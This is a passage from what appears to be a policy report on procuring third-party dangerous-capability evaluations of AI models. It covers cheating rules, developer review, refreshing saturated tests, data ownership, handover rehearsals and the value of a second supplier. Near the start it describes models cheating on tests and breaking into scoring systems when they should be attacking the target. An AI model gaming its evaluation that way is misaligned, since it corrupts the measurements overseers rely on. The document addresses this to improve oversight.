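METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest of the three figures. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the range is so wide. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. To judge the model, it also relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

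Suppose a government restricted any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would stay below the limit under one rule and exceed it under the other two. If the parties had not chosen a rule beforehand, each could see the results and then argue for the rule that suited it.

> Before the first run, the institute and the supplier agree in writing what counts as a success, a failure and cheating. The report gives the score under the agreed rule and under the alternative rules. If those scores fall on different sides of a limit, the report lists the result as inconclusive.

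In a cyber test, cheating can be evidence that a model is dangerous. A model that breaks into the scoring system instead of the target fails the task but still shows that it can break into a computer. The report therefore counts such attempts separately and describes them.

Writing the rules takes perhaps a week, and they will need revision when a model does something nobody foresaw. Earlier scores must be recalculated after each revision, or the institute will no longer be able to compare models. A supplier that wanted to reassure the institute could still label unusual but honest solutions as cheating. To make this harder, a second person grades a random sample of the runs without knowing which model produced them. The wording of the task also matters, because METR thinks prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

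### What the developer may change in a report

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would look only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

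An informal understanding is a weak basis for a government's decisions. The institute therefore signs the access agreement with the developer itself.

> The developer has ten working days to correct factual errors and to mark trade secrets for removal from any public version. It cannot change a conclusion. The institute always receives the full report.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar balance, in which companies get a structured chance to correct mistakes and the conclusions are protected from undue influence. They also want findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. The institute's reports therefore list the model version, its safeguards and the tools the model could use, so that an official who reads a report a year later can see whether it still applies.

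This clause adds two weeks, which may be a problem just before a release, but the institute can act on a provisional report in the meantime. A developer could defeat the clause by refusing access on these terms. Where the law does not compel access, the institute may have to accept more confidentiality than it wants, but it should not give up its own right to the full report.

### New tests at agreed prices

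A test stops being useful when the best models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, in July 2025 and declared it saturated about 14 months later, in September 2026. Tests of cyberattacks may last longer or shorter, but at the same pace, tasks written at the start of a three-year contract would need replacing twice.

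If the institute has not agreed on a price beforehand, it must negotiate with the only firm that knows the old tests, and a firm that bid low could then charge enough to recover its loss.

> When a model solves more than 80 percent of the current set of tasks, the institute may order a new set for £120,000, adjusted for wage inflation. It may order up to two new sets. An expert must have solved every task in a new set, and the best model available must solve fewer than 20 percent of them.

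The institute sets the option price itself, so bidders cannot quote a low price for the first set and a high one for the next. The institute pays nothing if it does not use the option, but it should keep the £240,000 in its budget, because an option it cannot afford gives it no bargaining power.

The supplier might write tasks that are hard for a bad reason, such as confusing instructions. The expert's solution helps catch impossible tasks, but not every task that is irrelevant to real attacks. The supplier could also write tasks that the next model will solve easily, so that the institute soon has to order another set. The contract therefore allows the institute to buy the second new set from the checker at the same price.

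Scores on new tasks can't be compared directly with earlier results. The institute therefore runs both the old and new sets on the same two or three models before it retires the old set, to see how the scores relate. The conversion will never be exact, because a model may improve at one kind of task and not at another.

### Materials for the next supplier

Before work starts, the institute settles who owns each part of the evaluation, so that it never has to pay to keep using its own tests. The Inland Revenue had to pay to keep using Accenture's system.

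| Material | Who owns it | How the institute keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks, answers and working solutions | The institute. For tasks that the supplier wrote earlier, it has a permanent licence that covers later suppliers | Encrypted storage on its own computers, with access only for named staff |
| Scoring code | The institute, apart from open-source parts | It stores the answers separately, so programmers can work on the code without seeing them |
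| Logs of every run | The institute | Restricted storage, because logs can contain working attacks and a developer's confidential information |
| Human baselines, the scores of people who tried the tasks | The institute | It receives the scores, qualifications and working conditions, but no names |
| Elicitation methods | The supplier. The institute has a permanent licence to the prompts, agent software and settings used in its tests | A later supplier may use them only for the institute's tests |
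| Access permissions | The developer grants them to the institute, which names the evaluator | It cancels the old supplier's accounts on the day of the handover |

> The supplier delivers all these materials with each evaluation, in formats that the institute's own harness can read. The institute withholds the second payment until the materials are complete.

Regular delivery is safer than a single handover at the end, when the supplier may have lost the contract and moved its staff to other work. The UK AI Security Institute already asks its suppliers of simulated networks for some of this material.

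Elicitation methods are the most difficult item because they are much of what an evaluator has to sell, and a firm that had to hand them to rivals might withhold its best ideas. As a compromise, the licence lets the next supplier repeat the old tests, while the first firm keeps its general methods and can sell them elsewhere. A supplier could exploit this by putting everything valuable into a "general" tool and delivering only a few prompts, so the contract requires the licensed software to reproduce the reported scores without the supplier's other tools.

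The people who set the human baselines also have to agree that a later supplier may use their scores, and the developer has to agree to let that supplier read the logs. Asking for these permissions at the beginning is much easier than tracing 30 participants three years later.

The files may still leave out what a newcomer needs to know, so the supplier writes a few pages each on its technical approach, its staff's expertise and the access they had. Thurnherr and colleagues list these as things the reader of a result may need to know. The supplier also describes methods it tried and abandoned. Such notes are dull to write and easy to skimp on, and the institute's own staff may not notice gaps because they have been in the meetings.

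Keeping the materials in order costs £35,000 in this budget. The supplier may also want a higher fee for work it cannot sell to anyone else. Under a fixed budget, it would offer a little less work for the same money.

### Rehearsing the handover

> In month 14, the checker receives only the delivered materials. Within ten working days it sets up the tests on clean computers and repeats 20 tasks on a model the institute has kept. It records every question it has to ask. The lead supplier fixes the gaps within a month at its own expense.

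The rehearsal tests the exit plan before the institute needs it. The Inland Revenue's two handovers suggest that early exit clauses help, although the computer systems differed in other ways.

For the first five days, the checker gets no help from the lead supplier. If it cannot start the harness, perhaps because a password or some software is missing, the institute has found a fault that would have been far more serious in an emergency. After five days, the checker may ask the lead supplier questions. Needing to ask only three suggests that a new firm could take over within weeks, while needing to ask 50 suggests that only the lead supplier knows how most of the evaluation works.

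The kept model should be open, so that its developer cannot change or withdraw it. The checker first runs the lead supplier's agent, and the scores should match the old ones within the agreed margin. If the checker then gets higher scores with its own agent, the handover has still worked, and the institute has evidence that the lead supplier's elicitation could be stronger.

The rehearsal takes place in month 14, after two evaluations, so that there is something to hand over and the institute has almost two years to use what it learns. It costs £35,000, mostly for the checker's time. Because the lead supplier knows the date, it can prepare a perfect set of files for the rehearsal and neglect them afterwards. A shorter repeat in the third year, on one test that the institute picks without notice, would discourage that.

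A successful rehearsal also helps at renewal, because the institute can show other bidders that the files work. Under the UK's *Procurement Act 2023*, a buyer cannot require bidders to have held earlier contracts with a particular public body, so the institute could not limit the competition to firms that had already worked for it. It might still give marks for relevant experience.

### What a second supplier is worth

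The checker is useful in a crisis as well as for back-checks, because its staff have security clearances and have already run the tests.

> The institute may transfer any evaluation to the checker, at the lead supplier's price, if the lead supplier fails a back-check, reports a serious fault in its equipment or comes under the influence of an AI developer.

The contract's change-of-ownership terms would have applied to Meta's investment in Scale AI. The contract also requires the run records that Irregular's customers needed. After a fault, the supplier must name the control that failed, as the column in SC Media suggests.

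Whether a second supplier is worth its £200,000 cost depends on guesses, but a calculation shows which ones matter. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the institute has to stop using the lead supplier during the three years. Delays and emergency work would then cost it £400,000 if nobody were ready to take over, but £100,000 if the checker were. Having the checker ready is therefore worth £60,000 on average, so the back-checks must be worth at least £140,000 to justify the rest of the cost.

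Suppose also that one evaluation in ten badly understates what a model can do, and that a back-check exposes half of these errors. Two checks would then expose an average of 0.1 errors per contract. The checks pay for themselves if exposing an error is worth at least £1.4 million to the government. That seems likely for a model that could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers, and less likely for one only slightly better than models already on sale.

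This leaves out how back-checks affect the lead supplier's behaviour and the renewal price. If the checker's experience reduces the cost of replacing the lead supplier from £300,000 to £100,000, the lead supplier can demand up to £200,000 less at renewal. As in the earlier low-balling example, competition for the initial contract would offset much of this saving, here because firms that expect to earn less at renewal would offer less work for the first £1.0 million. With a single bidder, the buyer would keep most of the saving.

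A lead supplier and a checker cost less than two equal suppliers with three evaluations each, and they work on the same models. Two equal suppliers would give the institute more security, but each would have to learn the whole job. If each also wrote its own tasks, the institute would pay another £250,000 for a second set and could not easily compare the results.

The institute can buy both roles in one tender with two lots. UK law lets a buyer limit how many lots one firm may win, if the buyer has an objective rule for deciding which lot goes to a firm that comes first in both. Here the best firm becomes the lead supplier and the next best becomes the checker. A buyer can also limit how many lots a firm may bid for, but that would be a mistake with only three or four capable firms, because each lot would attract only one or two bids.

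If only one outside firm can do the work, the institute's own staff will have to check it. The £200,000 for back-checks and £35,000 for the rehearsal would pay for about 390 working days at £600 a day. Two back-checks of 60 days each and a ten-day rehearsal need only about 130, so the institute would have money left for its own test equipment, and it would keep the knowledge when the contract ended.
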